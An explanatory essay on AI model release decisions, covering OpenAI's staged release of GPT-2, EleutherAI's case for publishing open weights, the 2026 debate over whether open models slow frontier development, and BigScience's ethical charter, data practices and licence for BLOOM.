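Between releases, OpenAI worked with four research groups. Each group signed a non-commercial contract, used a secure interface to the larger versions, or did both. The contract required groups to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

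Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first survey, which used the most readable samples as chosen by a person, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

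A spammer might not bother to read every sample, so Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. They used a program to clean up 300 stories from each version, then had 200 people per version each read one story and rate how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human.

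One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model was that its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version. This marginal-risk argument takes as its baseline a model that OpenAI itself had released three months earlier. Measured against the 355-million version, the full model's gain in credibility was more than four times as large. A developer can easily justify a staged release this way, because each step makes the next one look minor.

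The surveys were also narrow. In the automated test, every story continued the first sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Kreps and McCain asked whether a story seemed credible, which doesn't show whether it would change anyone's mind or how large numbers of such stories would affect a forum. The surveys also began after two versions of GPT-2 were already public. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), a later paper on these experiments, dates the first survey to 24 July.

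### Whether detectors could catch it

OpenAI tested a simple detector on an even mix of GPT-2 text and human writing, where guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, because that makes the text more predictable. But someone trying to avoid detection could choose words differently or fine-tune the model. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76%.

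The stronger detector OpenAI released in November identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a forum receives a million posts a day and GPT-2 wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. Short posts are harder to classify, since the detector needed roughly 70 English words to reach 90% accuracy.

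Detectors trained on text from the small versions of GPT-2 did worse on text from the large versions. This is a problem for staged release in general, which Solaiman and colleagues hoped would let them use findings from small models to prepare for larger ones. OpenAI had partly solved the problem in May by publishing samples from all four versions, which let outsiders study text from the largest model without having the model.

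### What misuse OpenAI found

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary and produced text that mostly matched its views, though the white supremacist model's output briefly criticised imperialism and Christianity. GROVER, an existing detector, missed most of the generated text. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be suspicious. The experiment showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but not that any group wanted to or that the propaganda would win recruits.

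OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage, and it had died down by mid-May. They acknowledged that they couldn't see what criminal groups or governments were doing, though they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

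The main evidence that release was safe came mostly from the smaller versions of GPT-2. It is weak evidence about the largest version, which the public didn't have for most of the period. The smaller versions may have been harmless, or not good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

### How outsiders rebuilt the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The best-known early attempt was by Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google supplied the specialised chips, which were the expensive part, for free under a research programme. Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July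 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

Leahy changed his mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2 after talking to other researchers. The copy was also poor. Leahy's *Addendum* reports that GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47 on a test of predicting the next word in a long passage, where lower scores are better. He thought the copy wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2, but he still withheld it because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undercut his argument for caution.

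Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, succeeded that August. They had no experience of language modelling either. They adapted the code for GROVER, a model that generates news articles and detects generated ones, collected their own web pages from Reddit links, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Their paper with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, valued the computing at about $50,000, and Google donated that too. Gokaslan and Cohen published the weights, arguing that withholding them protected nobody because so many people could train a similar model, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text.

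From then on, anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size, so OpenAI's delay could protect against misuse for about six months. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, explaining in its November announcement that it wanted to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

### The dispute over withholding it

*The Gradient* published an essay on each side. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a virus doesn't protect you from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew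 that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has done relatively little harm because everyone knows what it can do. Zhang also thought GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous, citing its four-horned unicorns. A correction to the essay weakens this point, since Zhang had linked to the wrong set of samples and the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's showpieces.

Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the danger lay in short texts, where coherence hardly matters. Faking public support for a policy takes thousands of different comments, each a sentence or two long. A large campaign of fake comments against American net neutrality rules was detected because the comments were nearly identical, and GPT-2 could easily vary them. Zelikman also doubted that scepticism would work as well for text as it had for photographs, because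 people rely on language for almost everything they tell each other. Readers who protect themselves by distrusting every comment can't learn much from the real ones.

Zelikman's description of the threat is the more convincing one in this exchange. It is less clear that withholding GPT-2 was the right response, because Zelikman expected someone to replicate it within months and conceded that governments and large corporations, which had the most to gain from fake comments, could build their own models.

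Critics also worried about the effect on research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that Google had fully published its BERT language model less than six months earlier and that a wave of new work had followed. If a respected laboratory could withhold its models, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy might do the same and call it safety. The EFF criticised how OpenAI had handled the release, without saying whether withholding GPT-2 was right. OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model before academics could, and had published a list of dangers instead of a proper risk assessment. Headlines about a robot apocalypse followed, and independent researchers could not check them.

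Zelikman proposed, as a compromise, giving non-profit institutions the model under contract for specific research, and OpenAI did roughly that with its four partners. Shevlane finds that OpenAI chose to keep the model contained when this conflicted with wider access for researchers. So most of the people who could have tested OpenAI's fears had to wait for the next release or build a copy.

Zelikman made the strongest argument for OpenAI's decision, which was that researchers should practise withholding models while the stakes were low so that it became a habit. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. GROVER's developers at first held back their largest versions, Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its models, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. But the EFF was right that OpenAI had followed the wrong procedure. OpenAI called its decision "responsible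 disclosure", a term from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has repaired it. Nobody could repair the public's readiness to believe what it reads, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. Zhang, who accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, asked OpenAI to commit to a date.

People still disagree about the lesson of GPT-2's staged release. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that forecasters like him tend to be right that a harm will come but are often wrong about when it will come and how bad it will be. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his warning against basing present policy on such forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "a level of caution disproportionate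 to [its] apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had helped run the staged release and later led policy work at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI now recommends learning from each system before deploying the next, which is close to what it did with the four versions of GPT-2.

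### What the nine months bought

The delay produced some useful things: the surveys, a public collection of GPT-2's output, two detectors and a contract that other laboratories could copy. OpenAI also hoped the public would learn to distrust what it read, but nobody measured whether it did. The delay mostly hurt outsiders, who lost months of research on the full model or spent time and donated computing power rebuilding it. Like most staged releases, the delay didn't stop anyone from training larger models.

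No outsider could hold OpenAI to its plan, and OpenAI's contracts bound only its partners. Anyone else with enough computing power could build a similar model from the method OpenAI had published. When several groups can build the same model, the public gets it as soon as one of them releases it. If five groups each had an 80% chance of holding back and decided independently, all five would hold back only about a third of the time. A group that publishes is not necessarily reckless. Gokaslan and Cohen, for example, thought that publishing would help people defend against misuse.

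Copying a model also gets cheaper over time. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that training a better model now costs $73. A leak can end a delay even sooner. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

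A developer can use a delay to finish a particular job, provided the job takes less time than others need to copy the model. With GPT-2, the closest thing to such a job was building a reliable detector for text the model generated, and OpenAI released the full model without one.

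## EleutherAI's case for releasing models to help safety research

Connor Leahy had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student and decided not to publish his copy, but he was soon arguing for release. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and let anyone download the result. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's paid service. The group worked on Discord, a chat platform, and anyone could join. Most of the volunteers were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to a history of the group by Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022).

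EleutherAI published GPT-Neo (up to 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) in 2021, then GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Each was the largest downloadable English model of its type at the time, though GPT-NeoX-20B was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The group also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of smaller models for studying how training works, and became a non-profit institute. It now counts more than 100 million downloads of its models.

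Donors supplied EleutherAI's computing power. VentureBeat reported that CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, offered its hardware in exchange for an open GPT-3-like model that its customers could use. EleutherAI had therefore agreed to publish a model before anyone could test it, which is almost the opposite of an ethics-first commitment.

EleutherAI defended its plan to release models in an essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, which was online by July 2021, when InfoQ (2021) covered GPT-J. EleutherAI considered AI safety one of the most important problems, but gave three reasons for releasing models anyway. It argued that some safety research needs the weights, that OpenAI did most of the damage when its GPT-3 paper showed that the method worked, and that withholding models doesn't fix the weaknesses in public debate that people might use them to exploit.

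### What researchers did with the models

EleutherAI thought the first AI system to transform society might be little more than a much larger GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about that dangerous system by studying smaller models of the same kind, provided they had the weights. Access to weights matters most for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers. EleutherAI also argued that models of GPT-3's size were safe enough to study, because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe.

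That last step is weaker than it looks because OpenAI could monitor GPT-3's users and cut off their access. GPT-3's record is therefore weak evidence of how people would use a similar model without supervision. It is better evidence against the danger that mainly concerned EleutherAI, a model escaping human control.

Useful research followed EleutherAI's releases. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) cite a study by Razeghi and colleagues that compared GPT-J's arithmetic answers with its training data, the Pile. GPT-J did much better on calculations with numbers that appeared often in the Pile, so some of its apparent skill at arithmetic was probably memory. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same check on GPT-3, because its training data was private.

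Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used EleutherAI's models to measure memorisation. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the Pile and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word. Larger models did so more often, and models were more likely to reproduce passages that occurred many times in the data. This matters for privacy because the passage might be somebody's address.

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used GPT-2 and GPT-J to study where a model stores a fact. They scrambled the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored its computations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The important ones were mostly in the middle layers. The researchers could make the model output that the tower was in Rome by rewriting a few weights in those layers.

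EleutherAI published 154 saved copies of each Pythia model from different points in training, along with the exact order of the data, which made it possible to study the training process. In one experiment, Pythia's developers repeated the last part of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender stereotyping in the finished model. Other researchers used Pythia to test sparse autoencoders, a method that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise.

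These studies are good evidence that outsiders need weights, but weaker evidence that they needed large models. Meng and colleagues did much of their work on the biggest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published, and some of the sparse autoencoder research used a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2. Critics had told Leahy at the start that GPT-2 was enough. He answered that researchers should study bigger models closely even if they couldn't say in advance what they would find. The memorisation study supports him best, since memorisation increased with model size.

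Several of the results also depended on the training data, which open-weight releases usually leave out. Weights alone would have been enough for editing facts but not for the studies of arithmetic and memorisation. By 2026 companies were also making the research argument for open-weight releases. An open letter Microsoft (2026) published in July said open weights let a broad community of researchers examine how models behave.

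### Whether the damage was already done

EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper. Building such a model turned out to be simple in principle, so anyone with enough money could follow, and OpenAI estimated that its lead was about six months at best. As evidence, EleutherAI's essay listed six large models from other organisations, including Google's Switch Transformer and Huawei's PanGu-α. The group also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anybody could.

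The list is slightly weaker evidence than EleutherAI wanted. Two of the six entries, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper. This suggests that companies were already moving towards large language models without the paper's influence, which helps the case for release but makes the paper seem less decisive. The volunteers were also a weaker example than they seemed, because they never built a model of GPT-3's size.

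More seriously, the list only shows who would build large models, whereas EleutherAI was deciding whether to publish one. Black and colleagues described the normal practice in early 2022 as training a large model, writing a paper about it and keeping the weights private. Someone else might soon have released the weights of a large model anyway. BLOOM, slightly larger than GPT-3, came out about five months after GPT-NeoX-20B. But EleutherAI members had contributed to BLOOM, so it isn't independent evidence of what would have happened without them.

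The group also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. That is plausible for disinformation run by governments, which can afford their own models, but it doesn't fit fake sexual images well, because much of that harm comes from ordinary people using free tools they could not have built.

### Whether withholding models protects public debate

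EleutherAI's remaining argument was about propaganda and fake comments. Its essay called language models a "Photoshop for text", much as Zhang had in the dispute over GPT-2, and said society had coped with Photoshop without banning it. It described the caution around language models as security theatre, because a company could put its model behind a paid service at almost no cost and claim to have made people safer while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms went on spreading falsehoods.

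This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but a delay could still be useful, because people can work on defences while they hold a model back.

As with GPT-2, though, no reliable defence was coming. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman said that nobody knew how to detect AI-written text reliably. Researchers had been able to download GPT-J for two years by then, so access to models had not produced a defence either. EleutherAI was probably right that waiting would have achieved little, but releasing the model also did little to solve this problem.

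### Models that are the first of their kind

The argument that others will build a model anyway assumes that somebody has already shown it can be built. EleutherAI's own estimate counts against this argument for the first model of its kind. If 99% of the damage comes from showing that such a model can be built, then whoever shows it first causes that damage.

Black and colleagues more or less accept this. They expected GPT-NeoX-20B to add little to capabilities research for two reasons. It was only the 13th-largest model of its type, and the most aggressive developers already had stronger ones. Everyone also already knew that making models bigger worked. Neither reason would apply to a model ahead of all the others, and they write that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

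In the essay, EleutherAI said it would keep private any "truly unprecedentedly large model (say one quadrillion parameters)", because nobody could know what such a system might do. A quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and more than 350 times the size of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

Size is also a poor measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to make models more capable without making them larger. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot says that changes in design and data made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. A limit based on what a model can do in tests would have followed EleutherAI's reasoning more closely than one based on parameter count.

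The limit never constrained EleutherAI, because the group never came near having such a model, and no outsider could have enforced it. Leahy has said that members also kept quiet about at least two advances in capability that they discovered before anyone else. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. Google researchers published the technique in January 2022, so the secrecy can't have delayed it for long. Phang and colleagues admit that a group whose discussions are public by default can't screen everything its members say and has to rely on their good sense.

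An open model's lag behind the leaders therefore matters a great deal. Scott Alexander puts the gap at about six months in 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects* and has built open models himself, thinks K3 cut it to perhaps three to five months. Lambert opposes bans on open weights but says publishing the weights of a model that no other can match would carry serious risks. He sees the gap as time for everyone else to prepare.

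### Whether open release speeds up capabilities

Safety researchers' biggest concern was that EleutherAI might be helping the people it worried about. Hobbhahn and Räuker raised this objection in a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A member of EleutherAI replied that its models were so far behind the frontier that they added very little to capabilities, whereas alignment research with any hope of applying to advanced AI might well require large language models. Hobbhahn and Räuker agreed that the models helped safety research, but researchers with no interest in safety could download them just as easily.

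Far more researchers work on other AI topics than on safety. Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers on AI safety from 2021, among at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning. But whether a release favors safety depends on how much it speeds up each field relative to the field's size. If a release led to 50 extra safety papers and 500 extra papers on everything else, safety research would grow by about 9% and the rest by about 1.5%. Safety would then make up a larger share of AI research, even though the release led to ten times as many extra papers on other topics.

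Nobody has measured the real figures. EleutherAI expected a favourable ratio because large companies had their own models and few safety researchers, while academics and independent researchers had no large models. This is differential technological development applied to a release, and it seems reasonable for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

This argument is less convincing for the group's other work. Phang and colleagues say that many language-modelling groups use the Pile and EleutherAI's software for testing models. Members also promoted rotary embeddings, a method outside researchers had invented for representing word order. Google and Meta later used the method in their PaLM and Llama models, though they might have adopted it without EleutherAI's encouragement. Still, code, data and methods are easier to build on than weights. Alexander's description of weights as something people can use but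 not improve upon is too strong, since people routinely fine-tune open models, but fine-tuning is much easier than training a better model from scratch.

EleutherAI has also described its influence differently to different audiences. On LessWrong, its representative called the contribution to capabilities very small. In the Senate statement, Biderman called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI and asked for more public funding. The statements are compatible, because the first was about particular models and the second was about a whole tradition of open research. But if open research drives innovation as strongly as Biderman says, it must also speed up dangerous capabilities.

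Among safety funders, the Long-Term Future Fund turned down an early application from EleutherAI because it saw the work as mostly capabilities research. Open Philanthropy later recommended $2.6 million over three years for the group's interpretability research.

Leahy's later views are consistent with his earlier defence of releasing a model much weaker than GPT-3. In 2022, when he was running an alignment company called Conjecture, he said that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, although he didn't think it was. He said four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI had gone into alignment. He also strongly disagreed with open-source groups that wanted to publish everything, and said EleutherAI had never had a policy of doing so. Conjecture kept its research private by default. According to the podcast Modern CTO, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US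 director of the campaign group ControlAI. He argued on the podcast that banning superintelligence might be the safest course.

### Whether open models slow the frontier down

In 2026 Dean Ball made nearly the opposite claim about open weights. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, he posted a list of observations on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full. He began the third with "Open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" and ended it by saying they "deter further AI capex" (spending on things like chips and data centres).

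Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball then explained that he meant the speed at which the best models improve. He thought open and closed models were about equal in how quickly they spread AI. But if a free competitor soon matches every expensive model, investors have less reason to pay for the next one. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to work on real problems is also a kind of acceleration. That is a fair point about the word "acceleration", but it doesn't address Ball's prediction about investment.

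Ball's employer sells closed models, so he has an interest in the claim. Lambert doesn't share that interest but agrees with him. He says cheap open models cut the profits that closed companies can reinvest and lower investors' estimates of those companies' future value, which makes it harder for them to raise money. He expects this to delay the most powerful systems somewhat, and welcomes the delay because it would give society more time to deal with new capabilities.

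Prices fit this account. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, then the most-used Chinese model, with Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. A customer who can switch to a model about 22 times cheaper has some bargaining power. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared.

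However, heavy use of open models doesn't necessarily mean that closed companies lose much revenue. Chizhik cites an estimate that Chinese open-weight models handled 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. If those tokens had all cost $1.15 per million and the rest $25, the open models would have received about 7% of the money. Some of their users would never have paid the higher price, and competition among closed companies would push prices down even if nobody published weights.

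The evidence on investment is mixed. Nvidia's shares fell after the K3 announcement, but Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) reports that running the most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open models could therefore increase spending on the chips that run AI while reducing spending on training. Only lower training spending would slow frontier development, and none of these reports identifies a company that cancelled or shrank a training run because of a free competitor.

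Both claims could be true of different models. GPT-J was too weak to take much business from OpenAI, so it could hardly have slowed the frontier by Ball's mechanism. Any effect it had probably came from the methods and tools around it. K3 is good enough to take customers from the leading companies, but Moonshot has also described its methods publicly, so the release could help those companies' engineers while reducing their revenue.

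In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that developers have only a few months after a release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays, but a developer's own safety tests use up the same months. If open models shorten that period, a company may spend less on its next model and have a stronger reason to release it before testing is finished.

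## BigScience and the ethical charter behind BLOOM

EleutherAI had agreed to publish a model before anyone could test it. BigScience, a larger volunteer project with some of the same people, tried to agree on its values while it was still planning its model. The organisers wanted an alternative to what they called the "train first, ask questions later" approach. The project ran from early 2021 to mid-2022, and more than 1,200 people registered. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, trained on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

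### A public supercomputer and its volunteers

The project grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French public bodies that built and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. They discussed how researchers could use its nearly 2,700 AI chips. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, they quickly settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Private companies were training such models without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt.

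The application for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. But the organisers had chosen what to build, and roughly how big, before anyone drafted a charter. The charter could therefore influence what kind of model BLOOM became, but not the decision to build one.

Participants formed 30 working groups on subjects ranging from law to the engineering of the training run. The organisers could trace direct contributions to 365 people in 38 countries, with more in the United States than anywhere else. Only 24 people answered a survey at the end, most of whom had worked without pay. They rated the project highly but criticised the dominance of English, even though the project's purpose was to make language models less centred on English.

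### How the participants wrote the charter

Members of the ethics group met every two weeks for months and exchanged written comments between meetings. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) lists the five values the group arrived at: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility.

The charter puts these values in no fixed order. Its drafters thought that Western theories such as utilitarianism tended towards a single definition of what matters, which didn't suit a project with members from dozens of countries. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people keep different values and look for a balance between them in each situation.

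The charter separates intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, from extrinsic (or instrumental) ones, which are means to an end. The five values above are intrinsic. Working across disciplines is extrinsic because it serves inclusivity, and the community could replace it if something else did so better. This distinction lets a project change its methods without debating its purpose again.

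An unranked list is easy for people with different ethical views to sign, but it gives them no way to choose when two values conflict. For example, openness favours publishing all the training data, while responsibility favours withholding a file of people's addresses. BigScience's working groups discussed such conflicts until they had dealt with every major objection, and in a few cases asked a core organiser to decide. Akiki and colleagues add that, near deadlines, Hugging Face often had to put its own resources into getting a decision made. A company that hosts a volunteer project can have a good deal of influence this way, even if it never overrules anyone.

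The organisers adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long ethical discussions but left them less room to argue about individual points. The charter, which BigScience published on its website, gives any member the right to object to a value. It describes no penalty for ignoring it and sets no condition that the project had to meet before training. According to the charter, nobody can easily predict how people will use the model, and it refers readers to the licence and the model card (a document describing a model's abilities, limits and intended uses). What the charter ruled out in practice therefore depended mostly on later decisions by the working groups.

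### Languages and carbon emissions

The value of diversity had its clearest effect on the choice of languages. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the organisers began with eight of the world's largest languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. They then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages, on the advice of language communities. After that, any three fluent participants could add a language if they promised to choose the sources and guide the processing. The organisers wanted speakers involved because software working without them tends to collect a lot of mislabelled or useless text.

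The charter set an immediate goal of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages, which BLOOM missed. Its list of languages doesn't include Russian, German or Japanese, even though Machine Learning Tokyo helped run the events where volunteers collected sources. The rule about expertise limited the project more than the target did. That was probably the right priority, since it's easy to include a language badly when nobody can check it.

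The number of languages also makes BLOOM sound more balanced than it was. The project's table lists 22 African languages among the 46 human ones, but together they make up about 0.43 gigabytes of the 1.6-terabyte collection, or 0.03%, while English makes up 30%. For Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, the model had about 170 kilobytes of text, roughly the length of a novella. Even so, the charter changed the direction of development. People who cared about diversity decided before training which languages the model would learn.

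The charter also promised tools to monitor and lower the project's carbon footprint. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the electricity for BLOOM's final training run caused 25 tonnes of emissions, against 70 tonnes for Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size. BLOOM used more electricity than OPT, 433 megawatt-hours against 324, but its emissions were lower, mainly because it was trained in France, which generates most of its electricity from nuclear power. BLOOM's total was about 81 tonnes when the manufacture of the equipment and the power it drew while idle are included. The project measured its footprint more thoroughly than most developers did at the time.

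### Consent and the web crawl

A BigScience working group designed an international network for managing training data. Rights holders would sign agreements with the organisations that stored their texts, specifying how others could use the texts. The group couldn't set up the network before training began. It did ask some providers for permission, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, and it kept each source separate for as long as possible so that people could trace where a text came from.

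The finished collection, ROOTS, combined 498 datasets. Because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the datasets' owners, BigScience could distribute only 223 of them directly, and researchers have to apply for access to the rest. BigScience put responsibility ahead of openness here, although *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) later restored some openness by letting outsiders examine the sources and give feedback on them.

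The project did less well on consent. Participants had picked the sources for 62% of the collection, but the other 38% came from a crawl, an automatic copy of a large part of the web. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that the crawl made the model easier to compare with earlier ones, which had also relied on web crawls. The project also needed more text, because it was about a third short of the amount that would make the best use of its computing time.

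The team tried to limit the damage. Native speakers of 13 languages set the rules for filtering out spam and machine-made pages, which removed 5% of the crawled documents in Basque and 49% in Bengali. Software deleted email addresses, phone numbers and similar details. But Laurençon and colleagues admit that this removed only some kinds of personal information, and that finding the people who wrote the crawled pages and asking for their consent was nearly impossible. They call the crawl "a point of tension" with the project's values of consent and privacy. The hand-picked sources also had this problem, because much of the Chinese text came from an existing web collection.

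BigScience could instead have trained a smaller model on only the hand-picked sources, which amounted to roughly 210 billion tokens. Research that appeared while BLOOM was training suggested that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used, so a smaller model might have lost less than the organisers feared. But it would not have matched GPT-3 in size, and matching GPT-3 was one of the project's founding goals.

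### Ethics first with a fixed training date

Akiki and colleagues explain that much of the data work should have happened in order. A project should first set rules for governing its data, then look for sources, then prepare and analyse the text, and then use the analysis to improve the rules. But BigScience had been given a slot on a shared supercomputer, and the text had to be ready in time for it, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success depending on the aspects".

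The schedule was tight. The project held its launch event in May 2021 and began training BLOOM in March 2022. In January 2022, about 30 legal scholars spent a week answering the working groups' questions about privacy, copyright and research exceptions in nine jurisdictions. By then, volunteers had been gathering text for some time, and training was only about two months away. The licence is dated 19 May 2022, more than two months after training began.

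BigScience started its ethical work early and used whatever was finished by the deadline. This is weaker than an "ethics first" commitment to delay training until the project has met certain conditions. BigScience made no such promise, and it went ahead with training when the data network wasn't ready. Starting early was still useful, because adding a language to a model's training data later requires more training, and nobody can trace a source if the developers mixed everything together at the start.

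Some promises are easier to keep by a fixed date than others, though. The project could write to a newspaper or document a dataset in a few weeks, but ten months was too short to found an international organisation. Getting consent from millions of strangers would have been hard however long the project had.

BigScience was also badly placed to wait. It was not a legal entity, so it couldn't raise money, hire staff or pay licence fees for text. If it had given up its slot on Jean Zay, it might not have got another. A project in this position can still decide in advance what it will drop if the ethical work is late. For example, BigScience could have said at the start that it would train on whatever text had passed its own rules by March, and accept a smaller model rather than lower its standards.

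### What the licence forbids

Once the weights were public, the licence was the main rule left. The organisers first considered banning commercial use. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), a later article in the same series, they dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with whether a use was harmful. For example, a free chatbot can harass people as effectively as a paid one. The organisers instead wrote a behavioural-use licence of a type known as RAIL (Responsible AI License), first proposed in 2018. They drew the banned uses from the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act.

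The main provisions of the licence, which BigScience (2022) addressed to anyone who uses the model, are as follows.

| Paragraph | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Anyone may use, change and share the model free of charge |
| 4 | Anyone who shares or hosts the model must pass on the use restrictions, supply a copy of the licence and mark any changed files |
| 5 | Users must obey the restrictions and require their own users to obey them |
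| 6 | BigScience claims no rights in the text a user generates, and the user is accountable for it |
| 7 | BigScience may restrict forbidden uses, remotely if it can, and users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version |
| 9 and 10 | BigScience gives no guarantee and accepts almost no liability |

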